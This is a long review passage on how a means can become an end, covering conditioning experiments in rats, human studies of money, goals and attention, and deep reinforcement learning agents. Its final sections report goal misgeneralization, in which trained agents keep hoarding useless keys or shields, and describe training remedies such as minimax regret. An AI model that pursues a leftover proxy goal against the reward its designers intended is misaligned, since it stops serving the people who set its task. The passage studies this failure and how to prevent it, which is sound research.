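So a second-order cue can keep its influence after the food loses its value, yet lose that influence when experience contradicts what the cue predicts, as an outdated prediction would. However, Gostolupce and colleagues report evidence that an animal can learn both that a cue is associated with something good and that the good thing will not follow. Learning the second may hide the cue's value rather than remove it.

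### Why the order of learning matters

Sharpe and colleagues compared second-order conditioning with sensory preconditioning, in which two neutral cues are paired with each other before either is paired with food. They gave both groups of rats 12 pairings of sound A with sound B and 48 pairings of B with food, and varied only which set came first.

Temporal-difference learning predicts that whether A gains value depends on the order of training. In sensory preconditioning, B is still worth 0 when A is paired with it, so the prediction error is 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and A gains nothing. In second-order conditioning, B is already worth close to 1, so the first pairing produces an error of about 0.9 and A begins to gain value.

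The rats behaved as the calculation predicts. The 15 rats with second-order training worked for A about as much as for B. The 22 with preconditioning visited the food port when they heard A but did not work for A. Earlier experiments found that these visits normally stop when the food is devalued, so they depend on the food's current value. The table shows how the three kinds of cue differ.

| Kind of cue | What the animal learns, in order | Effect of devaluing food on responses the cue triggers | Whether animals work for the cue |
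|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The cue comes before food | Responses to the food's location usually fall | Yes, and they still do when the food is spoiled |
| Second-order | Another cue comes before food, then this cue comes before that one | Responses usually survive | Yes, but nobody has tested this with spoiled food |
| Preconditioned | This cue comes before another cue, then the other cue comes before food | Responses fall | No, in the experiments by Sharpe and colleagues |

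Rats worked for sound Y even though, according to the Rescorla–Wagner model, it had no cached value. This makes Y an exception to the pattern in the table, which suggests that rats will work only for a cue with cached value. Y probably had not gained cached value after all, because then the rats should have kept pressing for it after the food was spoiled.

Sharpe and colleagues suggest that a preconditioned cue doesn't automatically give an animal access to the value of food because nothing valuable was present when the animal learned about the cue. Y, by contrast, always came just before pellets. If this is right, an animal can work for a cue purely as a means, but only if its training connected the cue with something it valued at the time.

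These results also bear on the use of dopamine as a measure of value. Many theories hold that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting cached value. But Sharpe and colleagues had found earlier that these neurons respond to preconditioned cues, which their rats would not work for, and they suggest that the neurons may also signal surprising information unrelated to value. A change in the dopamine response to a cue after devaluation would therefore not by itself show that the animal valued the cue differently.

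### Two responses in the same rat

Devaluation can weaken one response to a cue and leave another intact in the same animal. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015) trained 48 rats with a lever that slid into the chamber for eight seconds before sucrose arrived in a receptacle. The sucrose arrived whether or not the rats touched the lever.

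The researchers then made half the rats ill after they drank sucrose without the lever present. These rats later drank little or no sucrose. Before the rats could taste sucrose in the chamber again, the researchers presented the lever as usual but gave no sucrose. The rats that had become ill went to the receptacle less, but their approach to the lever did not decline, and Morrison and colleagues describe it as enhanced.

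The enhancement is less certain than the resistance. The main measure compared activity at the lever with activity at the receptacle, so it rises when a rat visits the receptacle less, even if the rat doesn't touch the lever more. It rose in the control rats because they had also stopped receiving sucrose, but it rose more in the rats that had become ill. Nearly all the effects of devaluation came from the goal-trackers, the rats that had favoured the receptacle in training.

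Morrison and colleagues believe that the lever had acquired a value independent of the sucrose, but a habit could also explain the result. Sucrose had followed the lever on every trial whatever the rat did, so it could have accidentally reinforced touching the lever. The new-response test avoids this problem, so the rats in Parkinson and colleagues' experiment are better evidence of acquired value than rats that merely approach a cue.

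The rats exposed to amphetamine had to press a lever for their food, and they too visited the food tray according to the food's value but pressed the lever regardless of it. Experimenters who recorded only one of these behaviours would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the food's value mattered, depending on which one they recorded.

This removes much of the apparent conflict between experiments in which devaluation weakens the effects of cues and those in which it does not. Looking for food where it usually arrives makes sense only if the animal wants the food, but touching a cue or working to produce it can continue for other reasons. When Burke et al. and Sharpe et al. tested rats with levers, they also removed the place where food had arrived, so the rats could not look for it there.

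### Training, type of food and method of devaluation

The amount of training may matter too. Rigoli points out that actions that earn food resist devaluation after long but not short training, and suggests that the same may be true of conditioned reinforcers. Nobody has tested this. Gerdjikov and colleagues cite related work by Holland, in which a cue paired with food a few times activates some of the same perceptual processes as the food itself, but stops doing so after many pairings. Responses to the cue should then depend less on what the food is worth.

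If Rigoli's suggestion is right, a cue that is only a means in a short experiment could acquire a value of its own in a longer one. The experiments varied a great deal in length. Gerdjikov and colleagues presented their cue 320 times in four days, and food followed it about half the time. Burke and colleagues trained their rats for two to three weeks.

An animal's sensitivity to the value of a reward can rise and then fall as training continues. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi et al. (2017) trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats to press a lever for food for two, eight or 16 days. They then let the rats eat either that food or ordinary chow freely for an hour before a test without rewards. Only the rats trained for eight days pressed less after eating the food they had worked for than after eating chow.

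The result after 16 days fits the usual idea that habits form through repetition, but the rats trained for only two days had little time to form a habit. They may not yet have connected the lever with that particular food. If the same were true of cues, a rat could keep working for a cue after devaluation because it had learned too little about what the cue predicted, and an experimenter could mistake this for an acquired value.

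The kind of food can also change the result. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* trained five rats to press a lever for sucrose and five for grain-based pellets. The two groups pressed at similar rates in training. When the rats were repeatedly tested after eating their fill of the reward, only the sucrose group became insensitive to the devaluation. Parkinson and colleagues used sugar, and Burke and colleagues used sucrose pellets, so their results may not apply to every food. But the lever study had only ten rats, and they were working for the food itself.

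Making an animal ill can cause it to refuse a food for days, while feeding it until it is full reduces its desire for the food only for a while. An animal may not know that fullness has this effect if, like Balleine's rats, it has never eaten that food on a full stomach.

Rats usually press less once pressing delivers food that has been paired with nausea. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* also describes an exception in rats given eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. After the pairing, these rats visited the food tray less, so they had evidently learned to dislike the food. Yet when pressing delivered it again, they pressed about as often as rats whose food had not been paired with nausea.

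Eticlopride may have prevented the rats from learning from the bad outcome, much as setting the learning rate to 0 would, or it may have strengthened the habit so much that the bad outcome had little effect. In either case, the rats kept working for food they no longer wanted, and there was no separate cue whose value could explain why.

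## Human evidence from money, goals, habits and effort

Money is the most familiar example of a means that has become an end. People can tell an experimenter what they want, and the experimenter can change how much they value a reward with a single sentence. But experimenters can't control a person's history as closely as a rat's, so it is harder to be sure that a person ever wanted something only as a means.

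### The love of money

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. His opponents replied that people also want virtue for its own sake. Mill agreed, and used money to explain how. He wrote that money was originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people wanted it only for what it would buy. Because they associate money with those things, many people come to want money itself. Mill observed that people often want to have money more than they want to spend it, and that the first desire can keep growing while the second fades. This resembles the rats that kept working for a light after losing their taste for the food.

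According to Mill, such people want money as a part of happiness, because merely having it makes them happy. G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that this contradicts Mill's main argument, because if people want money for its own sake, pleasure is not the only thing they want. Mill could answer that he saw no difference between the two, since he believed desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact.

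The dispute affects whether money counts as a terminal value. Someone who hoards coins only for the warm feeling of counting them still treats the coins as a means, and would accept a pill that produced the same feeling. But if a person's reward function assigns a positive number to having the coins, that person treats them as an end, whatever feelings come with them. Hoarding alone does not show which of these is true of a person.

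Mill also wrote that "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself", sometimes even against our deliberate preference. He distinguished such habits from acquired ends, which we do desire for themselves, long before experimenters had a test to tell them apart.

It is hard to test whether people value money for itself, because money buys so many things. B. F. Skinner, in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, calls it the archetypal generalized reinforcer, meaning a conditioned reinforcer linked to many different rewards, and says that it reinforces people even when they don't exchange it. But an experimenter can't spoil everything that money buys, the way one can spoil sugar for a rat. Even an old man who wants nothing in the shops may save because he fears illness or hopes to help his grandchildren, in which case his money is still a means. Better evidence would come from someone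 who kept collecting banknotes after the government had withdrawn them, knowing the notes could never be spent or sold.

Skinner also thought that a conditioned reinforcer becomes more valuable when it is linked to several primary rewards rather than one. Rigoli reports that experiments have given this idea modest support at best, and suggests instead that money gains value by leading to reward in many contexts, such as the markets of different towns. Researchers have not tested that proposal systematically. Both ideas concern how strongly people want money, not whether they want it as an end.

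### Motives that outlive their origins

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that changes like the one Mill described explain most of adult personality. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) argues that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree stops depending on its seed. In his examples, a sailor who went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A student takes a compulsory course and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a careless job, even when careful work costs him money.

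Allport was arguing against theories in which the original need never goes away. William McDougall traced all adult interests to a few instincts, and attributed a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac to the parental instinct. Psychoanalysts similarly traced interests to the sexual instinct. Allport replied that a handful of needs could not explain the variety of things people want, and that the theorists disagreed about which needs to list.

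However, hidden rewards don't require any such instinct. The sailor may have enjoyed the company and excitement from his first voyage. If so, those rewards remained when he no longer needed the wages, and no means had become an end. Rigoli cites evidence that companionship, like curiosity, attracts very young children even when it brings no other benefit, and some psychologists add a basic need to feel competent. A musician who began practising to silence critics and carries on after they have gone may simply enjoy improving. Money is a better example of a means becoming an end than music or sailing, because it offers little to enjoy apart from what it buys.

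Behaviourists had another explanation, cross-conditioning. If an angler has always fished in warm, sunny weather, that weather may become a cue that makes him feel like fishing. Allport considered this a minor effect, since it would make people's interests depend on chance. He pointed out that people actively look for things that suit their interests. For example, people who care about art notice and remember more of the art items in a newspaper. Cross-conditioning may explain why the angler wants to fish today, but it does not show whether he wants to fish for its own sake.

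Allport also cited animal experiments in which behavior persisted, but they don't show why it did. In one, rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when full. Like Balleine's rats, they may not have known that food was worth little on a full stomach. In another, an experimenter twice irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no remaining irritation, but the rats still cleaned their ears much more than other rats did, as we would expect if the cleaning had become a habit.

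Allport's discussion of phobias is more informative. The writer W. E. Leonard traced his severe phobia to a childhood incident in which a locomotive frightened him. He could explain why he had been afraid then but not why he was still afraid. If the fear had depended on a mistaken belief about locomotives, understanding its origin should have helped. An explanation would not change a cached value, which changes only with experience, and people with phobias usually avoid the experience that would correct it. The fear could therefore have been an outdated forecast of harm that remained after he had lost all the beliefs that supported it.

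### Skill, habit and effort

McDougall's objection forced Allport to narrow the theory. If practising a means turns it into a motive, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives. Yet adults walk, talk and dress thousands of times without developing a passion for any of them, and do them mainly to achieve something else.

Allport accepted most of this. He replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. A child learning to walk does so for its own sake, and a new driver is eager to drive, but both lose this eagerness once the skill becomes automatic. Allport compared the learner to someone with an unfinished task, and cited experiments in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones and went back to them despite opposition. On his account, science, art and love keep motivating people for life because nobody ever perfects them.

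The reply implies that repetition makes an action automatic without making people want it, which separates habit from value. But it also weakens the claim that means turn into ends. If people have a general desire to finish what they start and to master what they find difficult, then the learner driver has applied an old motive to a new activity. When driving becomes easy, the desire for mastery remains and shifts to something else. This explanation fits the miser less well because owning money takes little skill, although the desire to finish could still apply, since a hoard is never complete.

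Allport's example of effort has the same weakness. He reports that people worked faster when employers offered special incentives, and that they kept up the pace after the incentives ended. They might have come to value hard work, but they might also have found quicker methods that took no more effort. Their managers might also have begun to expect the higher output and to penalise anyone who slowed down. Allport himself describes the faster pace as a habit.

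To find out whether pay had made effort valuable in itself, an experimenter would have to test effort on a task other than the one that was paid. The experimenter could pay one group more for trying harder at a task, and pay another group the same total regardless of effort. Both groups could then choose between easy and hard versions of an unfamiliar task, knowing that neither version would pay. If the first group chose the hard version more often, a habit formed on the paid task could not explain it. The experimenter would still have to check that the first group had not merely become more confident of success or learned to expect praise for trying.

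### Goals that become rewards by instruction

People can start to treat a neutral thing as a reward because someone tells them it is their goal, even if it has never been paired with a reward. A child told to find a red pebble is pleased to find one, although red pebbles have never led to a reward before.

McDougle and colleagues tested this in 2022 by giving participants feedback as either numerical points or an abstract image labelled as the goal. Brain regions that receive dopamine showed similar reward-related activity for both, but participants learned less well from goal images. In one part of the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, the prediction-error signal for goal images did not reach statistical significance. The signals were more reliable in people whose prefrontal cortex had responded more strongly when they were told the goal. Molinaro and Collins describe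 these results and extend the experiment in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*.

In the follow-up, participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, each trial began with two fractal images, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". Then they saw one of the pictures and pressed a key. The correct key always produced the goal image, and a wrong key produced the other one. In the remaining blocks, the feedback was +1 or +0. The table gives the average accuracy, which would be 33 per cent for random key presses.

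| Goal images | Participants | Accuracy with points | Accuracy with goal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new pair on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| The same pair throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

In the first version, each image was meaningless until a few seconds before it served as a reward. The instruction alone was enough for people to learn from it. The image had not gained value from being paired with food, money or points, so conditioned reinforcement cannot explain how people learned from that particular image.

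The participants rarely failed to recognise a goal image, so forgetting the goal explains little of the difference between images and points. Keeping the same pair of images reduced the difference from 14 percentage points to 3, which suggests that remembering a new goal each time used mental capacity that people needed for learning the keys. In the second version, participants also rated getting a goal image as slightly less rewarding than getting points (3.41 against 3.60 out of 5). In the model that best fitted their choices, a goal image was worth an average of 0.94 points, although the estimate was uncertain.

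This doesn't show that the image became a terminal value. In the first version, it was a reward on one trial and irrelevant on the next, so its value evidently depended on the current goal. Participants could also tell from the image that they had pressed the right key, and someone who wants to do well in an experiment would value that information as a means. Instruction can therefore give an outcome value very quickly, but the value may disappear just as quickly when the instruction changes.

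In the second version, the goal image may have begun to gain more lasting value. Participants liked the two fractals about equally before the experiment, but by the end they rated the goal image 0.65 points higher on the five-point scale. Familiarity could explain this, since people often come to like what is familiar, and participants saw the goal image more often as feedback because they were right about three-quarters of the time. Liking a picture more also does not show that someone will work for it. The researchers could have tested that by ending the task and offering a new action whose only result was the old goal image.

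### From a remembered goal to an automatic one

An instructed goal could become a terminal value if people stopped consulting it and began to value its outcome automatically. Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, propose how people might stop consulting the goal. People initially hold the goal in working memory, which has limited capacity and which they also use to solve the task. With consistent practice, they reduce the goal to a simple rule, such as "purple images are good", and move it to long-term memory. They can then recognise success without effort.

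In one experiment, 54 students worked with one to four pairs of goal and nongoal images in each block. Only one pair mattered on any trial, so they never had to remember more than one goal at a time. They still learned less well as the number of pairs increased, and even with a single pair they did worse than with points.

Interference between similar images could have caused this, so a second experiment with 51 students kept the number of images constant. Each block used eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, a single feature identified the four goal figures, such as being filled in. In others, students needed all three features to tell goals from nongoals. They learned the keys better when the simple rule worked, by an estimated 3 to 13 percentage points. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for mistakes in recognising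 the goal figures.

The students also had to press a separate key to "collect" each goal figure. Their average time to do so fell from 422 milliseconds in the first set of blocks to 316 in the second, which reused the same figures. Students who collected rewards faster in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in the faster condition. This fits the idea that automatic valuation frees mental capacity. But the researchers note that causation could run the other way, since students who have learned the right keys can expect the goal figure and respond to it sooner.

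A cached value could also explain some of the improvement, because an image would gain value each time it accompanied success. The researchers argue against this because showing goal images more often did not by itself improve learning. However, that experiment used more goals than working memory could hold, and they accept that repetition probably helps when there are few goals. In another experiment, people learned less well when the same image was sometimes a goal and sometimes a nongoal. This counts against the idea that people can just follow the latest label without their learning getting worse. It also fits with cached values, because an image with a mixed history would have a middling value.

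Molinaro and Collins connect their theory with value capture, a philosophical term for adopting a simple measure in place of the richer values it was supposed to represent. A student might start out using grades to judge how much she has learned and end up caring mainly about grades. A rule in long-term memory could make this easier by letting her value a grade without thinking about learning. But the participants in these experiments were still pursuing the goal when the researchers measured its effects, so the results don't show whether the stored rule would have kept influencing them after the goal ended.

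### Attention after the money stops

Researchers have measured where people look to study what remains after payment ends. *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* describes a widely used design by Brian Anderson and colleagues. Participants first search for a red or green circle and report the angle of a line inside it. One colour usually earns a high reward and the other a low one. In the second stage, participants search for the shape that differs from the others, colour no longer matters and they earn no rewards. Sometimes one of the wrong shapes appears in a previously rewarded colour.

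*Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011) found that a distractor in the formerly high-paying colour slowed people's visual search more than an equally noticeable one in the low-paying colour. The effect disappeared over several hundred trials. *Reward predictions bias attentional selection* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2013) reported that people were most distracted by formerly rewarded colours when they had recently received high rewards and expected more, even though the colours had nothing to do with those rewards.

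One objection is that people had searched for these colours in the first stage and may simply have kept doing so. *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* (2015) describes this objection, which Le Pelley and colleagues had raised earlier. But practice at finding a colour can't easily explain why the high-paying colour distracts people more than the low-paying one, since they searched for both. Two experiments in *Value-based attention capture* (2020) replicated the basic effect, and in one of them a rewarded colour attracted more attention than a colour people had searched for without reward. Colours associated with losing money did not attract extra attention.

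Le Pelley's group removed the problem by making the coloured shape something to avoid. In *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli* (Le, Watson and Le Pelley, 2024), participants earned a fruit by looking quickly at a diamond among circles. One circle was blue or orange, and its colour showed which fruit they could win. One fruit was worth 500 points and the other 10, and points became money at the end. Participants lost the fruit if they looked at the coloured circle, but they still looked at it, and more often when it signalled the valuable fruit.

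After 384 trials, the researchers changed what the fruits were worth and told participants the new values. This is a human version of devaluation, since the colour still leads to the same fruit. Some participants continued to see which fruit they had won, while the others learned only whether they had won a fruit.

| Value of the two fruits after the change (before: 500 and 10) | Did participants see which fruit they won? | Effect on attention |
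|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | No | Still looked more at the old high-value colour |
| 10 and 10 | Yes | Still looked more at the old high-value colour |
| 500 and 500 | No | Still looked more at the old high-value colour |
| 500 and 500 | Yes | Still looked more at the old high-value colour |
| 10 and 500 | No | Knowing the new values did not overcome the old preference |
| 10 and 500 | Yes | Preference switched to the new high-value colour |

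The first four groups had 25 to 28 people each. Everyone could state the new values correctly, and nearly everyone in the first two groups knew which colour went with which fruit, so a mistaken belief does not explain why their eyes kept going to the old colour. A habit strengthened by reward does not explain it either, because looking at the coloured circle had always cancelled the reward.

A stale cached value that updates slowly might explain both the persistence and the reversal. Suppose that each colour's value starts at what its fruit was worth in training, and that on each trial, participants who see the fruits correct 2 per cent of the difference between that value and the fruit's current worth. When both fruits are worth 10, the gap between the colours averages about 45 per cent of its original size over the 96 test trials with each colour, so people should still look more at the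 old high-value colour. When the fruits' values switch, the new high-value colour overtakes the old one after about 35 trials.

Two results fit this explanation less well. When both fruits became worth 10, the old preference showed little sign of shrinking during the test, although a stale value should have gradually declined. People who saw which fruit they won kept the preference as strongly as those who did not, even though they had more information to correct it. Le and colleagues suggest that people make the effort to reset their attention only when one outcome is worth more than the other.

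Earlier researchers had devalued rewards by letting people eat or drink their fill. According to Le and colleagues, Pool and colleagues found some evidence that people then paid less attention to an image associated with the smell of chocolate, while De Tommaso and colleagues found no such reduction for an image associated with a drink. Participants in those experiments were not penalized for looking first at the image associated with the reward, so they may have done so deliberately.

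These experiments show that a cue can keep drawing people's attention when they know that its reward has lost its advantage. They don't show that people want the colours. The bias was strongest in the fastest eye movements, which start about 200 milliseconds after the shapes appear, and it made people lose points that they were trying to earn. A person can be unable to ignore a ringing phone without valuing the sound. A new-response test would be needed to show that people would also work to see the cue.

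### The stability of adult values

Ethical values last far longer than any of these effects. Rigoli reviews evidence that people acquire most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults. Rigoli takes this as a hint that acquired rewards may resist change in adulthood.

Rigoli suggests how such a value could begin as a means. A child wins approval by attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to parents. Each becomes rewarding in itself, and the child's brain then infers their common feature, respect for tradition. From then on, the person seeks to respect tradition even in unfamiliar situations. Rigoli stresses that this is speculative, because experiments on conditioned reinforcement have used concrete cues such as lights and tones.

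The evidence of stability is correlational, and the stability could have several other explanations. The approval may never have stopped, because adults tend to choose friends, spouses and communities that share their values. In that case, respecting tradition could still be a means to approval after fifty years. Inherited temperament could also keep people's values steady, and people surveyed repeatedly about their values may try to answer consistently.

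Some values may never have been means to something else. Rigoli argues that people also adopt other people's aims by imitation, without first being rewarded for pursuing them. A daughter who sees her father care about honesty may start to care about it too. Honesty could then be a terminal value for her from the beginning, so its persistence would not be evidence about how means become ends.

People whose circumstances change sharply provide a better test than people whose lives stay the same. Rigoli notes that radical life changes may alter values even in adulthood. Researchers could follow emigrants who grew up in a community that rewarded a certain value and then moved to one that ignored or punished it. If the value faded as approval disappeared, it was probably still partly a means. If it lasted, researchers would have to check that the emigrants were not still receiving approval from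 relatives at home or expecting to return.

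## Deep reinforcement learning agents tested where the subgoal is useless

A researcher can change a neural network's circumstances and nothing else by training it in one set of mazes, freezing its weights and moving it to another set. With people, much else usually changes at the same time. The researcher can also keep a complete record of which actions earned reward in training.

### Keys that open nothing

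Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstration of this kind with keys and chests, using a design that Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. They adapted the environment from Heist, a game with computer-generated mazes. The agent sees the game screen, which shows an inventory in the top right corner. When the agent reaches a key, the key moves to the inventory and stays there until the agent uses it to open a chest. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests.

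The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it without further training in mazes with the ratio reversed. The agent collected every key before it opened the last chest. It also occasionally tried to reach the keys in the inventory display, and then spent the rest of the episode chasing keys it already had while chests remained unopened. Agents from separate training runs behaved similarly.

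Langosco and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys the agents took or how often an agent got stuck on the display. They do report a much lower average reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes. This is weak evidence by itself, because the number of chests an agent could open may have differed between the two kinds of maze.

Hoarding also loses the agent fairly little reward in this game. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour lowers the value of a chest opened afterwards by only about 5 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). An agent that chases the inventory display loses far more because it never opens the remaining chests.

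### Wanting keys or approaching them

Taking every key had always helped the agent in training, and the researchers suggest that it learned to "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They add that this goal may be easier to learn than the intended one, because an agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

The agent's movement towards its inventory display is evidence that it did not value having keys, because an agent that wanted keys would have no reason to approach ones it already had. The network had more likely learned to approach anything that looked like a key. This rule would have caused little trouble in training, where chests were plentiful and the agent could soon use each key. In the test mazes, unused keys accumulated in the display, which had rarely happened before.

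The agent's persistence is not a sign of strong desire either. Its network had no memory and received one frame of the game at a time, so it had no information about whether the agent had been trying to reach the same keys for a hundred steps.

Another experiment shows how much these agents can depend on simple visual features. An agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, although its training reward had never distinguished colour from shape.

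Langosco and colleagues offer a formal criterion for when an agent has a goal, but it doesn't separate a value from a habit. The criterion compares two possible sources of a path through a maze, an agent pursuing some reward and a "device" that follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it sees. In tests on simulated paths in a grid, when a path led competently to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. But the devices in this comparison could see only the square directly in front of them. A rule such as "go to the nearest key" requires seeing farther than that, so a network following it could easily pass as an agent with a goal.

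Their most useful evidence about causes comes from a different game, CoinRun, in which the agent runs past obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

The researchers then examined the critic, the part of the network that forecasts reward. They compared its forecasts for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The forecasts were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had assigned value to the place where the reward used to be rather than to the coin.

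But the critic's value estimates do not explain where the agent went. When the end wall was made passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials, even though the critic gave its highest value to the position just in front of the wall. The actor had learned to move right rather than to seek out the wall that the critic had learned to value.

The critic only guides training. Once training stops, the actor chooses every move without it. The researchers did not check whether the critic gave surplus keys a high value, but even if it did, that value would not be what made the trained agent collect them. The actor could contain its own estimate of the keys' value, but a learned habit of approaching keys is enough to explain everything these agents did.

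### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a second case in which agents kept pursuing a subgoal that had become useless. Their agent moved around a grid, earning a reward of 1 for each apple and losing 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields. If a monster ran into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappeared. Shields never earned a reward themselves and were useless once the monsters had gone.

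One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. Others trained in episodes of 100 or 200 steps, which included time without monsters. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters early on. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after that, and gathered fewer apples as a result. The others then picked up shields only about as often as an agent that moved at random.

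This experiment has two advantages over the one with keys. The agents trained on longer episodes provide a comparison, as the control rats did in the experiments with drug cues. Apples also remained available throughout, so agents visibly gave up apples whenever they detoured for a shield.

The results have several possible explanations. The agent trained on short episodes had almost no experience of a grid without monsters, so it may have chosen its moves as though monsters were still a threat. It may also have learned a habit of approaching shields. Shah and colleagues place its behaviour between that of an agent that always prefers shields and one that prefers them only when monsters are near. They note that their definition of goal misgeneralization does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

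### Varied training as a remedy

If hoarding comes from training in which keys are always useful, adding some mazes with useless keys should prevent it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In another game, agents learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So the amount of variety needed depends on the task.

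*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured what share of training mazes must be rich in keys to stop agents from over-collecting them in a version of the keys-and-chests game. Most of the mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a varying share had 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode ended after 128 steps or once the agent had opened three chests, the most possible in either kind of maze. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, agents over-collected keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the mazes were rich in keys. In a simpler game, in which the agent had to reach cheese rather than a dish, a corresponding share of 1 per cent was enough.

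The paper's alternative is to choose the training mazes by regret, which is the reward an agent could have earned in a maze minus the reward it did earn. Suppose a hoarding agent opens the equivalent of 2.9 chests in a maze with few keys and 2 in a maze with many, when the best possible score is 3 in both. Its regret is 0.1 in the first maze and 1 in the second. If only one maze in a thousand has many keys, hoarding there lowers the agent's average reward by about a thousandth of a chest, so ordinary training does little to correct it. A program that selects for high regret will find the rare mazes with many keys and train the agent on them repeatedly.

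The paper proves that this works in principle. With rewards scaled to a maximum of 1, a policy within a small amount ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward under any mixture of the mazes. Under ordinary training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can be within ε of the best average reward whenever the share of revealing mazes is no more than ε. This second result shows that such a policy could pass training, but not that training will find it.

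In practice the method's success depended on how well the program could estimate regret. The most flexible version also made altered copies of the mazes in which the agent had done badly. This version performed well when it could calculate the best possible score exactly, even if only one maze in 100,000 had surplus keys. But it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that score from the agent's best result so far. An agent seldom gets a high score by chance in a maze with only three chests, so the program underestimated the best possible score and failed to detect the agent's failures.

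The researchers also counted the keys agents carried in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent never needs more than three keys in these mazes, so carrying more suggests over-collecting. The number of keys carried rose as the reward fell, which supports the claim that hoarding caused the poor results. The measure is imperfect because some surplus keys may lie on the shortest route to the chests, and an agent that is merely slow to find chests will also carry its keys for longer.

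Agents trained only in mazes with many keys did well there but did worse than the other agents in mazes with few keys. If they had learned that keys are for opening chests, they should have searched harder when keys were scarce. They may instead have learned a rule that suited the mazes they trained in, as the hoarders did.

These results show that a network doesn't necessarily learn to hoard keys just because keys come before reward, but they don't show why some agents did. Training in mazes with surplus keys penalises hoarding whatever causes it, so it would tend to remove the cause whether that was a mistaken expectation, a habit, a stale value or a terminal value.

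### Goals left over from earlier training

Many AI systems go through several stages of training, and a goal from an early stage may survive into a later one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to find a coloured shape in a maze, such as a blue diamond. Twelve agents trained on a single goal. Another 96 trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for another 3 million. To measure what each agent preferred, Brown and Young put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

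The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly, given that training had rewarded them only for reaching one goal at a time and never for ranking unfamiliar objects. The researchers used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. They then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair, leaving out near-ties. The predictions were right about 90 per cent of the time across these agents and another 190 whose training included unrewarded distractor objects.

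Agents often kept their earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, as with red diamonds and then red crosses, the agent came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

Brown and Young explain both results with a model related to the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises the goal's total value to 1. After training on blue diamonds, blue and diamond are each worth 0.5. Training on red crosses then gives red and cross 0.5 each, and leaves blue and diamond unchanged. But if the first goal was a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins. Training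 splits the remaining 0.5 equally between the two features, so red ends at 0.75 and cross at 0.25.

In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to all 298 agents and compared it with simpler models. The error in the table is how far the predicted choices were from the observed ones.

| Model | Preferred object predicted correctly | Error for two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
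|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.7% | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 87.1% | 0.202 |
| Considers only the last stage | 77.3% | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome an equal chance | – | 0.378 |

An agent's whole training history therefore predicts its behaviour much better than its latest goal does. The order of the stages adds little overall, though it mattered more when two goals shared a feature. The researchers trained only one network for each sequence of goals, and all the networks had the same design, so other designs might behave differently.

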